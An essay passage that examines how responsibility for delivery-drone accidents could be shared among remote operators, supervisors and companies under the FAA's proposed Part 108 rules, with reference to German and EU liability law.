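The operator with 16 drones could be in a weaker position. Suppose a drone lowers a parcel onto a child who, according to the log, was visible for 15 seconds before being hurt. Investigators replaying that drone's video already know where to look, but the operator had 15 other drones to watch and may have been helping one of them. With the 18-second response time in the helicopter example, even an operator who noticed the child at once would have responded too late. Investigators could still truthfully report that the operator had a stop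 button and did not press it.

A stop button costs little to install, and it can shift blame to the operator even when it prevents few accidents. Investigators would judge the operator more fairly by asking whether a competent operator with the same screen and workload would normally have acted in time. The company could find this out before an accident by testing its operators in a simulator with hazards they don't expect.

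Operators can still be partly to blame for a crash. If the screen had shown a missing-drone alert for seven minutes, and the operator had ignored it and approved another flight along the same route, some blame would be fair because the operator would have had the information, time and authority to prevent the second crash.

### Can responsibility rest with the company?

Holding the company responsible solves a good part of the problem. The company decides how many drones each person watches, what appears on the screen and which sensors the drone carries. It can fix these things after an accident, while an operator can only try to pay closer attention. Having to pay for crashes also gives the company a reason to test whether its stop buttons work.

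Part 108 would mainly change whom the FAA can hold to its rules. Separate laws govern compensation. US employers generally already have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. In Germany, the keeper of a drone is liable for damage it causes even if nobody was at fault, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that an operator was slow. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It could make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a faulty update even if nobody shows that a particular engineer was careless.

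None of this prevents a company from sacking the coordinator after a crash, or a prosecutor from charging one. According to the FAA's fact sheet, companies would have to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight. Those records could identify the coordinator, but they could also help the coordinator's defence. They would include the time and length of each flight, so an investigator could work out how many drones the coordinator was supervising when the accident happened. The fact sheet lists unplanned landings and losses of control among the events companies would have to report, but not interventions. Regulators would therefore hear about many failures without learning how often a coordinator had prevented one.

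Blame could also move up to the operations supervisor, who would have "final authority" over every drone in the fleet but might have no power to change the software or refuse a daily delivery target. A supervisor in that position would be another moral crumple zone. A supervisor who is responsible for the fleet needs to be able to ground it without asking the people who would lose money.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. A retailer could buy drones from one company and traffic data from another. The FAA would regulate all three, but the retailer would be responsible for safe flights that depend on software it may not be able to inspect. Responsibility is easier to assign at Wing and Zipline, which design and fly their own drones. A company that buys its drones needs a contract that gives it access to fault data and lets it stop flying without a penalty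 after a bad update.

The coordinators need some authority too. A coordinator who finds 16 drones too many on a stormy afternoon should be able to hand some over, or keep the next few on the ground, before anything has gone wrong. If the company counts every late parcel against the person who held it back, coordinators will be reluctant to use that authority.
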